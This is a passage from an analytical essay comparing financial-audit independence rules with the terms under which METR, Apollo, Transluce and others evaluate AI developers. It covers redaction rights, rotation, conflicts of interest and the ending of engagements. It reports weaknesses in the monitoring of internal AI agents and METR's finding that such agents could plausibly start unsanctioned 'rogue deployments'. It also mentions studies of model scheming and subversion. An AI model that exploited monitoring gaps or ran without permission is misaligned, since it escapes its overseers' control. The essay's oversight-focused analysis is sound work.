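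Anonymity creates a problem that redaction does not. If a report on four companies describes a serious weakness at one of them without saying which, readers will suspect all four. The careful companies get less credit than they deserve, and the careless one faces much less pressure to improve. Auditors do not have this problem because an audit opinion always concerns a named company. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the participants. This probably made it easier for four competitors to join the same study, but it made the report less useful to anyone choosing between them.

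METR also held back some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it listed this practice among the effects of needing good relationships with the companies. Most careful authors would leave out such claims, but the practice is fair only if flattering claims have to meet the same standard.

### Anthropic's veto and what replaced it

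Anthropic's terms are easy to confuse because the company announced new ones on 15 October 2026 and METR published three documents about it over the following three weeks.

Anthropic gave up the veto in the announcement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported the next day that METR would be able to publish its conclusions about Claude's safety without Anthropic blocking them. The new terms also limited redaction to set categories of information. Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as examples of what it considered commercially sensitive.

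METR's review of 20 October appeared after the announcement, but the older terms still applied. Those terms gave Anthropic a veto, which it did not use. Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes and improved part of their method after hearing Anthropic's comments. They expected different terms to govern future work.

The two documents that METR published on 5 November are harder to classify. One assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined what Anthropic had written on the subject in August. Both state that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than one limited to set categories, but neither statement of terms mentions a veto.

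The most likely explanation is that an earlier agreement still applied. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October, so the work must have started about two months before the announcement. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, which fits an older arrangement better than the employee-like access announced in October. But neither METR nor Anthropic has said in its summary of the terms that an earlier agreement applied, and readers should not have to infer from dates which contract governed a report.

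Even the narrower right might not have saved much of the evidence. A study of how fast a company's research is moving has to draw on facts about its computing power and training, which Anthropic had given as examples of commercially sensitive information. A short list of categories protects an evaluator only if the categories are narrow or someone other than the developer decides what belongs in them.

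METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it redacted the material because it could speed up other developers. This reason also has some merit, since faster competitors would worry the people who asked for the study. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider who cannot see the material cannot tell which consideration weighed more.

There is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its power to redact simply to avoid embarrassment. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version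 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have redacted this comparison, which drew on non-public information and did not flatter the company, but it let METR publish it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It also calls for them to be open, with developers' help, about their methods, findings, access and the terms they work under, and to be able to report where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees. An evaluator does not have full editorial control in any ordinary sense if the developer can remove any non-public information, even if the developer leaves the conclusions alone.

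### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI is more specific about why a developer may remove something. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and the other on testing, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

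The ban on removing bad news is a clear improvement on the November 2025 clause, which named no grounds for refusal. It will be hard to enforce, because almost everything Apollo learns about an unreleased model is both confidential and potentially embarrassing, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality as its reason for a deletion. The ban will work best against crude requests, such as a request to delete a sentence that contains no confidential facts. The summary also leaves open who decides if OpenAI requests a redaction that Apollo thinks is unjustified.

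Under a separate rule in the agreement, Apollo can publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI has reasonable grounds for wanting such a rule. An engineer may be mistaken or may know only part of a system, and a chance remark should not become the company's official position. An attestation also lets readers hold OpenAI responsible if the statement turns out to be false.

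Before signing an opinion, an auditor also gets a letter in which senior managers confirm, among other things, that they have provided all the relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know about. If they refuse, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion and will ordinarily disclaim an opinion or withdraw. But the letter only supplements the auditor's other evidence. An auditor can act on what a junior employee said without managers confirming it, whereas Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation unless it can find out the same thing another way.

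The rule could also discourage employees from telling Apollo anything awkward. They already know that Apollo can speak freely only to people on an agreed list. To get an attestation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and on a small team this may reveal who said it.

The terms that applied to each report, or will apply to future ones, differ widely:

| Report or terms | Could the developer stop the report? | What it could remove | What it removed |
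|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Yes, by withholding approval | Anything it would not approve | Not disclosed |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No | A company's own non-public information | Some details, noted only if METR thought them highly relevant |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part | Nothing |
| METR's two documents on Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | No veto mentioned | Any non-public information | In the assessment, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
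| Anthropic's new terms, announced 15 October 2026 | No | Set categories of information | Too early to tell |
| Apollo's two planned reports on OpenAI | No veto mentioned | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; employees' statements without attestation | Reports still to come |

### One finding under each set of terms

Suppose a developer says publicly that it monitors nearly everything its AI agents do inside the company. An engineer tells an evaluator that her team turned the monitor off for long coding jobs because it slowed them down. An internal dashboard shows the monitor covers 62% of the agents' work. The evaluator concludes the public statement is false.

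Under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, the evaluator would need written approval to publish any of this. The engineer's remark and the dashboard would both count as confidential. If OpenAI refused, nothing in the excerpts would entitle the evaluator to tell anyone, and the contract's terms are also confidential. OpenAI might approve a general sentence about gaps in monitoring.

If the company had objected, METR could still have published a conclusion about weak monitoring in its *Frontier Risk Report*, but not the figure or the interview. The company could also have asked METR not to name it. Since the false statement would be highly relevant to the risk, METR would probably have told readers that it had left something out.

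The terms of the 20 October review let Anthropic decide what was published. Anthropic's behavior suggests that the whole finding might have been published unchanged. But Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, and the public would then have seen neither the finding nor METR's disclosure that a veto existed.

Under the terms of 5 November, the 62% figure could be redacted, and METR could list it among the evidence it was unable to discuss. The conclusion might be redacted too. METR said it could freely share its "highest-level conclusions about risk", which would cover a general judgement that the company's safeguards are weak. "The company's public statement is false" is more specific, and it reveals a non-public fact. Anthropic let METR criticise the phrase "less than two", so it might allow this as well, but it would not have to if it can redact any non-public information.

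The terms Anthropic announced in October would give METR a stronger position. The figure does not concern computing power or how models are trained, so to withhold it the company would probably have to argue that publishing it could help an attacker. That might be true while more than a third of the agents' work went unmonitored, but not once the company had fixed the gap. A redaction with an expiry date would therefore protect the company's security without hiding the false statement permanently.

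At OpenAI, Apollo's position would depend on its evidence. If Apollo saw the dashboard for itself, it could establish the finding without the engineer, and OpenAI would need a reason other than embarrassment to remove the number. If Apollo had only the engineer's word, OpenAI could decline to attest, and Apollo could report that refusal, though a reader might not learn what the engineer had said.

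An auditor of a large listed company meets this kind of problem when it tests the controls that keep the accounts accurate. Suppose the company says two managers sign off every large payment, but a clerk tells the auditor that staff skip the second signature when busy, and an internal log shows that only 62% of payments have both. The auditor would check its own sample of payments. If there is a reasonable possibility that the gap could let a material error into the accounts, it is a "material weakness", and the auditor must publish an adverse opinion on the company's controls. If managers leave the weakness out of their own published assessment, the auditor must say so and describe it.

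Investors would probably never see the 62% or hear about the clerk, since both would stay in the working papers. They might not hear about the weakness either, because the opinion would be clean if the company fixed the control early enough for the auditor to test it before the end of the year. The auditor would report a less serious but still significant problem only to the audit committee, in writing. An auditor publishes less about how it reached a finding than METR tries to, but the company cannot keep a serious enough problem from investors if it has not fixed it.

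### Whether describing the redactions is enough

Disclosing a developer's veto does not protect readers from its effects, because the disclosure appears only in published reports. Suppose 30 out of every 100 reviews would embarrass a developer, and it vetoes half of those. The public then sees 85 reviews, of which 70 (82%) are favourable, although the true share is 70%. Each of the 85 could accurately state that the developer had a veto and removed nothing from that report. Readers would need a list of all the reviews that evaluators had started, including unpublished ones.

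Describing redactions works better, because the report is still published and readers can see how much of it they have to take on trust. In METR's November assessment, for example, the estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, according to Lorica's summary. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment settled on about two. Readers can tell that the published numbers were not enough to settle the matter, and that the staff relied a good deal on their own judgement, which was informed partly by evidence they could not publish.

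The description also puts more pressure on a developer that redacts. Anthropic's redactions drew critical coverage, and on 27 November the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to ask the company about them. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

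Experts who have only a description of the evidence cannot examine it for themselves and disagree. This matters more here than it would for a simple fact, such as a bank balance, because even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. METR's staff cannot easily supply what is missing in conversation either. Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, they should base any comments about a developer on public information and avoid even confirming that they lack access to something, because that could also reveal information. Redactions pose the same difficulty because a precise description of what is missing may reveal it.

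METR's earlier work suggests how to describe redactions more usefully. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions to its own report. METR read the text before and after redaction. It judged how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they outweighed the public's interest, and whether any of the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified on balance, and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred.

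METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models, and Anthropic added some of this information to the public version. An evaluator that can call a redaction unjustified has more influence than one that can only report the redaction. But METR still could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR had expected its assessment to depend on, so it published the questions without them.

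Readers can also lose information without redaction, when an evaluator revises its report after talking to the company. An earlier version of the 2025 review raised 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version raised 12, three of them significant. Much of this reduction was good, because Anthropic had fixed problems in its own report. Auditors also get clients to correct errors before publication, and investors rarely hear about those errors. METR disclosed the totals for the earlier version, which an auditor would not normally do.

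METR (2026) went further in May by publishing both its original review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. It recommended that people read the original, and each document had an appendix explaining the differences. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Publishing both versions takes almost no extra work and lets readers judge whether a conclusion softened because the evidence improved or because the company complained, but only if the developer cannot remove the first version.

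The closest substitute for a PCAOB inspector would be a second reader. A developer that cannot make the evidence public could show the full report to another qualified evaluator, or to a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, under the same confidentiality rules that METR accepted. That reader would publish a short statement on whether the evidence supported the conclusions and whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic praised its existing work with the institute in its letter to the committee, so it already has a British partner it trusts with sensitive information about its models. The second reader would have to be free to publish an unfavourable statement, because otherwise the developer would control that statement too.

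## Rotation and personal ties

An evaluator that is free to publish may still be lenient with people it has worked with for years or hopes to work for. Audit regulators limit this risk through rotation, which requires partners, and in Europe whole firms, to give up a client after a set time. They also restrict job moves between auditor and client, and ban the people on an audit from owning the client's shares. No AI evaluator or developer appears to require rotation. Evaluators have rules about shareholdings, but they have published much less about past employers, job offers and friendships.

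### The rules for auditors

A US audit firm must replace the lead partner on a listed company's audit after five years, along with the partner who reviews the lead partner's work. Both must then stay off that audit for five years. US law doesn't limit how long the firm itself can audit the same company. KPMG audited General Electric from 1909 until Deloitte took over for the 2021 accounts.

In the EU, a listed company, bank or insurer must also change its audit firm, normally after ten years, and the old firm cannot return for four. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. Germany abolished its extensions in 2021, after the payments company Wirecard, which EY had audited for about a decade, admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist.

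Auditors may have to wait for a minimum time, called a cooling-off period, before taking a job with a client. If someone from the audit team becomes the client's finance chief, or takes another senior job overseeing its accounts, within about a year of working on the audit, the whole firm loses its independence and the client needs a new auditor. The rule is meant for people who would be presenting accounts to their former colleagues, so the same person could take a marketing job there immediately. People who move from the client to the audit firm cannot work on the audit of any period when they were at the client.

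Auditors must also tell their firm if they talk with a client about working there. Once negotiations start, the firm has to take them off the audit and review the work they have already done.

Members of the audit team and their spouses, partners and dependants may not directly own any shares in the client. Friendship is harder to regulate, but an auditor who befriends a client can fail the SEC's general test of independence. In 2016 EY paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two of its partners who had become too close to clients. One had spent more than $100,000 on travel and entertainment while befriending a client's finance chief, and the other had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer.

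### Whether changing the firm helps

The main argument for rotating firms is that a new auditor has no past decisions to defend. An auditor that has approved a doubtful valuation for eight years would have to admit its own mistake to reject it in the ninth. An auditor may also be more careful if it knows a competitor will soon examine the same accounts. A firm that must leave in two years also has less future income to protect than one that expects to stay for 20.

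Critics of mandatory rotation argue that a new audit firm knows least about the client at the start, when it has to rely on managers to explain the business. In a 2003 study ordered by Congress, the Government Accountability Office estimated that audit-related costs could be 43% to 128% higher than normal in the first year after a forced change of auditor.

Early research mostly supported keeping the same firm. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found that US companies' accounts were less reliable in an auditor's first two or three years than in years four to eight, and no worse after nine or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit relationship, and no more likely in long ones. But most of these companies had changed auditors without a rule requiring it. A company in trouble is more likely to lose its auditor, so some of the problems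 found in the early years may have led to the change of auditor rather than resulted from it.

Italy provides a better test because it has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, normally after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year but charged 16% less, then raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. The accounts were less reliable in an auditor's first three years than later. However, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that Italian auditors became stricter in the last three years before they had to leave, as supporters of rotation would expect.

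Changing only the partner costs less, but the evidence for it is also mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied corrections that Chinese auditors required before accounts were published, which outsiders normally don't see. Auditors required more of them in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using PCAOB data on US audits, found little evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed or better when a new partner arrived.

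In August 2011 the PCAOB published a paper that asked for comments on firm rotation but did not propose a rule. The 100 largest US companies had kept the same auditor for an average of 28 years. But the board acknowledged that a preliminary analysis of its own inspections showed no link between how long an auditor had served a company and the number of problems found. Hundreds of people and organisations replied, and most opposed rotation. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring it. The Senate never took up the bill, but the board's chairman said in early 2014 that the board had no active project on the subject.

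The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, turned to disclosure instead of requiring companies to rotate audit firms. Since 2017, auditors have had to state in their audit reports the year they began auditing the company, and to name the lead partner in a public filing.

### The same evaluator since 2023

Transluce's conflict policy has no rotation clause or cooling-off period, and neither appears in Apollo's published rules or METR's public summary of its policy.

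METR's dated list of assessments shows how long one evaluator can keep working with the same developers. Between March 2023 and September 2026, it published 12 reports on models it had tested in partnership with developers. Nine covered OpenAI's models and five covered Anthropic's; two of these covered both. In October 2025, METR also reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. Since that month, it has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

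The auditors' rotation limits would not yet have forced any evaluator to step aside. Someone who led METR's work on GPT-4 could continue until March 2028 under the American five-year rule, and METR could continue until 2033 under the EU's ten-year rule. But a lead audit partner normally signs only five annual opinions before rotating off, and METR has already reported on OpenAI's models nine times. The comparison is rough because each test is much smaller than an audit, but a limit in years may be too loose for a field that produces several reports a year.

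METR's reviews also show what a developer and the public would lose through rotation. For its May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR reused confidential evidence from a March review, including the company's answers to its questions. It also drew on its own measurements of four Claude models. Those measurements helped persuade METR that the risk was very low, even though it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A new evaluator could have read the published measurements but would have had to ask for the confidential answers again. METR still criticised the company's reasoning despite their long relationship.

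METR alone ran the pilot with four competing developers in early 2026, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If its methods miss a type of risk, outsiders could be falsely reassured about all four companies.

### Shares, past jobs and job offers

The rules that Apollo and Transluce have published are closest to the auditors' rules on shareholdings:

| Personal tie | US auditors | Apollo | Transluce |
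|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | None for the audit team, their spouses, partners or dependants | Recusal for a financial interest | Recusal for a significant financial interest, including one held through a spouse, partner or dependant |
| Past job at the company | No work on periods when employed there | No specific published rule | Staff report potential conflicts; recusal or closer supervision is possible |
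| Talks about a job | Report the talks and leave the audit; the firm reviews past work | No specific published rule | As for a past job |
| Friendship or romance | General test of independence | No specific published rule | As for a past job |

Recusal means that the person takes no part in the evaluation. Apollo Research's published norms do not define "financial interest", so readers cannot tell whether the term includes a spouse's shares. Transluce covers spouses, but the word "significant" may permit a small holding that an auditor could not have. Transluce also requires automatic recusal only for a stake in the developer under evaluation. An employee with a large stake in Anthropic would have to report a potential conflict before testing an OpenAI model, but Transluce could let the person take part under extra supervision.

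METR relies more on disclosure. It has disclosed that its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Sharing a centre can help evaluators learn what developers are doing, but someone who writes a harsh report may have to keep seeing the people they criticised. Readers cannot learn from a general statement about social ties whether anyone who worked on a particular report was close to the people whose work they evaluated.

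METR gave more detail about a conflict of interest in its November 2026 study of Anthropic's research. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. An audit firm would have had to arrange the same review and also remove the person from the audit as soon as negotiations began. One person's conflict could matter in such a small team. METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, so one person working full time would have done about 40% of the work.

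Readers know about this case only because METR volunteered it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that METR could still answer "No" to AEF-1's employment question. Transluce's policy follows the AEF-1 standard. The question covers only whether evaluation staff concurrently work for the developer or a direct competitor, and leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

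One of Bak-Coleman's examples is the economist Tom Cunningham (not the Cunningham who testified on Sarbanes-Oxley), who left OpenAI and joined METR in 2025. METR credits him in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others in early 2026. The *PNAS* rule would have required disclosure of his old job. The auditors' rule would probably have allowed him to do the work if he no longer had a financial interest in OpenAI, because the report covered a period after he left. A former employee can also be biased against the company. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy.

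Luke Hewitt's case, another of Bak-Coleman's examples, comes closer to an auditor checking its own work. Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model's behaviour on mental health. The subjects were different, and past work for a developer does not trigger Transluce's automatic recusal, but readers would reasonably want to know about his work for OpenAI.

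None of this shows that either man's judgement was biased, and evaluators have good reasons to hire people like them. Someone who has worked at a developer knows which records exist and which questions its staff would rather not answer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI before she started the group. Barring staff from assessing a former employer for a few years after they leave it would let old ties fade without excluding such people permanently.

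Research on job moves in finance gives some reason to worry about job offers. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they rated had inflated those companies' ratings before leaving. But Kempf (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate, so the hope of a better job can also encourage good work. Studies of auditors also differ. Menon and Williams (2004) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that had former partners of their audit firm as officers or directors. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found no such problem at companies that hired financial executives straight from their auditor.

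A cooling-off rule for evaluators could be as narrow as the American one for auditors. A former evaluator could take most jobs at a developer but would have to wait a year before writing or defending safety claims that former colleagues review. This would remove the most awkward conflicts without making it much harder for evaluation organizations to recruit people who may later want an AI company's salary.

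### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

An offer to buy an evaluator is a bit like a job offer to its whole staff. According to the report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer because it thought it could be more valuable another way. If a client's job offer tempts one auditor, the audit firm can assign a colleague instead. Goodfire would have had nobody else to assign, because everyone there with shares stood to gain from a sale.

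The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, although its owners may have been hoping for a better offer. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is a second conflict. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI for that reason alone. These ties matter less while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire publishes a judgement for outsiders to rely on, it should disclose any approach from OpenAI and its date.

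### Whether evaluators could rotate

In theory, a developer needs only a few evaluators to rotate firms. If it uses *n* evaluators in turn, each for *T* years, an evaluator waits (*n* − 1) × *T* years between terms. To meet the EU's four-year gap, terms would have to last at least two years with three evaluators, or four years with two.

Rotation would require evaluators that can replace one another. SecureBio and Goodfire, for example, are too specialised to take over METR's study of Anthropic's research easily. A strict regulator might also exclude Goodfire from assessing Anthropic because Anthropic invested in it, Accenture because it helps other businesses use Claude, and Transluce because Anthropic employees have donated to it. That could leave METR and Apollo to alternate in four-year terms, although frontier AI evaluation has existed for less than four years.

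With rotation, evaluators would also spend more of their time learning about new companies, as the Italian audit firms did. In an eleven-week study like METR's, a new team that needed four weeks to learn the company's systems would lose more than a third of its time. If the developer could choose the next evaluator, it could use rotation as a respectable reason to replace a strict one.

Rotating individuals is more realistic. An evaluator with six people inside a developer could replace two of them every year. Everyone would leave after three years, and after each change four of the six would still have at least a year's experience there. METR could do this at one company, but it lists only 25 technical staff. Teams of six at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would take 24 of them, and people leaving one team would often have to join another at a direct competitor. Developers would probably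 object, because these people would know the first company's secrets.

Having two evaluators examine the same question at once would test an evaluator's judgement more directly. France has long required many companies to have two audit firms. OpenAI's four assessors have mostly separate tasks, so one is unlikely to catch another's mistake. METR's study of OpenAI's largest training run is close in subject to Apollo's study of training incentives. If Apollo could examine the same run, the two evaluators could reach separate conclusions from much of the same evidence.

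Two evaluators working together would not provide the same check as two reporting separately. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on a joint exercise inside OpenAI and reported weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. Readers got a single shared account. The field is also so small that people move between evaluators. Ryan Greenblatt, formerly Redwood's chief scientist, is now on METR's technical staff, so even separate reports from the two groups might not be fully independent.

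A review by a second team would take much less work than a second evaluation. METR's eleven-week study took about 27 person-weeks, so a reviewer who spent two weeks on the evidence and reasoning would add about 7%. The reviewer should come from another organisation, because METR's staff share its relationship with the developer. Such a reviewer could catch a conclusion that was too favourable to the company, but would be less likely to notice questions the first team never asked.

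Accounting has a precedent for this compromise. US rules exempt an audit firm from partner rotation if it has fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners, provided the PCAOB reviews each exempted audit at least once every three years. The exemption exists because a small firm may not have another suitable partner. Evaluators have the same problem, but no equivalent of the PCAOB reviews their work.

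Evaluators could copy the PCAOB's disclosure rules without waiting for any developer to agree to rotation. Each report could give the year the evaluator first assessed the company, the names of the people who led the work, and any jobs, consulting work or employment talks those people had with AI companies in the previous four years.

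## Losing the engagement or the access

An evaluator's rights to examine and publish are worth little if the developer can end the work as soon as it goes badly. Listed companies can drop their auditors too, but they must announce it, let the auditor respond in public and hire a replacement. No AI developer or evaluator appears to have published terms that require any of this. Employees who talk to evaluators may also fear for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact there.

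### When a company drops its auditor

A listed US company can dismiss its auditor at any time without giving a reason, but it must file a public notice with the SEC within four business days. The notice must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether the audit committee approved the change, and whether either of the auditor's last two annual opinions was less than clean. It must also describe any serious disagreement with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit in roughly the last two years, even if the two sides settled it.

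The auditor then writes a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company must publish the letter, normally within ten business days of the notice. A company that conceals a disagreement therefore risks having the auditor contradict it publicly.

EY resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer on 24 October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on what the company's managers and audit committee told it. The company disclosed the resignation four business days later, on 30 October, and its share price fell by about a third. It disagreed with EY's decision, and a board committee later reported finding no evidence of misconduct by managers. But Super Micro still needed an audit, so it hired BDO in November and filed its overdue accounts the following February.

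Before finally accepting a company that is changing auditors, the new auditor has to question the old one. It asks about the managers' honesty, any disagreements, any fraud or illegal acts that the old auditor reported to the audit committee, and why the old auditor thinks the company is changing auditors. The old auditor needs the company's permission to answer. If the company refuses, the new auditor has to consider what the refusal implies before accepting the job.

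Under British law, an auditor that stops auditing a listed company, bank or insurer must always give the company a written statement explaining why. If the statement raises matters that shareholders or creditors should know about, the company has 14 days to circulate it or ask a court to block it. The court can do so if the auditor is using the statement to get needless publicity for something defamatory. The law also treats removing an auditor over a disagreement about accounting as unfair to shareholders, who can challenge the removal in court.

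None of these rules keeps an auditor in place, but a company that loses its auditor must find another. Sports Direct, a British retailer, struggled to do this in 2019 after Grant Thornton decided to leave. The four largest accounting firms would not take the job, and the company reached its annual meeting in September without a new auditor. The government can appoint an auditor when a British public company fails to, but Sports Direct eventually hired a smaller firm, RSM.

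### Whether switching gets a better opinion

Changing auditors in the hope of a more favourable opinion is known as opinion shopping. Chow and Rice (1982) found that US companies were more likely to change auditors after a qualified opinion. But companies that switched were no more likely than companies that kept their auditor to get a clean opinion the next year.

That comparison could miss successful opinion shopping. Companies have most reason to switch auditors when they expect another bad opinion, so those that switched might have done even worse by staying. Lennox (2000) tried to allow for this using data on British listed companies from 1988 to 1994. He estimated what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice, and found that unfavourable opinions would have been significantly more common. By his estimates, companies did shop successfully, some by keeping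 an auditor they had reason to think would be lenient. The result depends heavily on his statistical model, since nobody can observe the opinion a company would have received otherwise.

Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) later found signs of opinion shopping in US auditors' opinions on internal controls too, particularly where audit firms faced more competition. Who decides whether to dismiss the auditor also seems to matter. Carcello and Neal (2003) studied companies that had just received their auditor's first warning that they might not survive. Companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor.

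The rules on changing auditors therefore don't prevent companies from shopping for a more favorable auditor, though they make it slower and more visible. An AI developer can avoid an unwelcome evaluator more easily, by no longer having that kind of evaluation at all.

### What evaluators' agreements provide

Two of the embedded assessments at OpenAI have a fixed length, four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. A fixed length lets readers know when to expect a report, but does not by itself stop the developer from ending the work sooner. Transluce's published summary of its terms is fairly full, covering access, costs, staff selection, appeals and redactions, but it does not mention what happens if either side leaves early. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments have headings on scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication,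 but none on ending an assessment.

Amodei promised "ongoing" access at Anthropic, which is better than six weeks if the company keeps its word. Amodei did not say how long Anthropic would have to provide access, or what notice it would give before ending it. The full contracts are private and may cover termination, as commercial contracts usually do. But an ordinary termination clause would probably let either side leave at short notice, and would not require anyone to tell the public.

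Transluce's terms include one partial safeguard. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above OpenAI's managers should notice if the report never arrives. The public would find it harder to judge what it had lost, because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The timing also gives OpenAI some influence. Six weeks from early December is mid-January, so Transluce may be finishing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company over the broader assessment planned for early 2027.

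### The silent exit from METR's pilot

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate its early 2026 pilot with four developers. The pilot produced a public report of more than 300 pages, but its agreements let any company leave without readers learning that it had taken part.

A company kept this right until it approved some of its own non-public information for the public report. Since METR's private reports came first, a company could apparently have read METR's findings, disliked them and withdrawn without being named. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. If one did, the public report could make the industry look safer than METR had found it, even if every sentence were accurate.

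METR wrote that any company could have withdrawn partway through the pilot for any reason, and that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with companies led to the silent exit and to its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims.

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this, and its main finding gives that position some support. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. An evaluator that cared mainly about pleasing the companies would have been unlikely to publish that. METR also found that the agents could not have made such deployments highly robust, which was better news for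 the companies.

METR is not well placed to judge how much the relationships affected its report, because it has no version written without them to compare. Any effect is more likely to be in what METR left out than in what it wrote. The redactions are a larger worry, because METR explained how it decided which unflattering claims to drop but not how it decided which redactions to contest. It did say that future assessments should follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

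### Why access matters without a fee

An auditor that loses a client loses income, which other clients can replace. METR takes no fees from developers, so it would lose no fee if Anthropic stopped working with it. But it would lose access to Anthropic's internal records and unreleased models, which only Anthropic can provide.

METR would still have money and staff, and could keep testing models that anyone can use. But donors presumably support METR partly because it can see things that other researchers can't, and some of its staff may have joined for the same reason. Deeper access makes this worse, because a team with desks, company laptops and months of accumulated knowledge has much more to lose by annoying the developer than an evaluator that tests a finished model over the internet for three weeks.

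Some evaluators also do research with the companies they assess. Apollo Research and OpenAI have jointly tested training methods meant to prevent scheming and studied how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. If an assessment damaged that relationship, Apollo could lose a research partner as well as a client.

OpenAI also depends on its evaluators to some extent. Altman had publicly promised access to outside evaluators, so a break with a well-known one would embarrass the company. EconoTimes reported that Apollo complained publicly in December 2026 that OpenAI was narrowing its assessment. Apollo evidently thought the complaint was worth the risk to the relationship. But embarrassment constrains OpenAI much less than the need for a signed audit opinion constrains a listed company.

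### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

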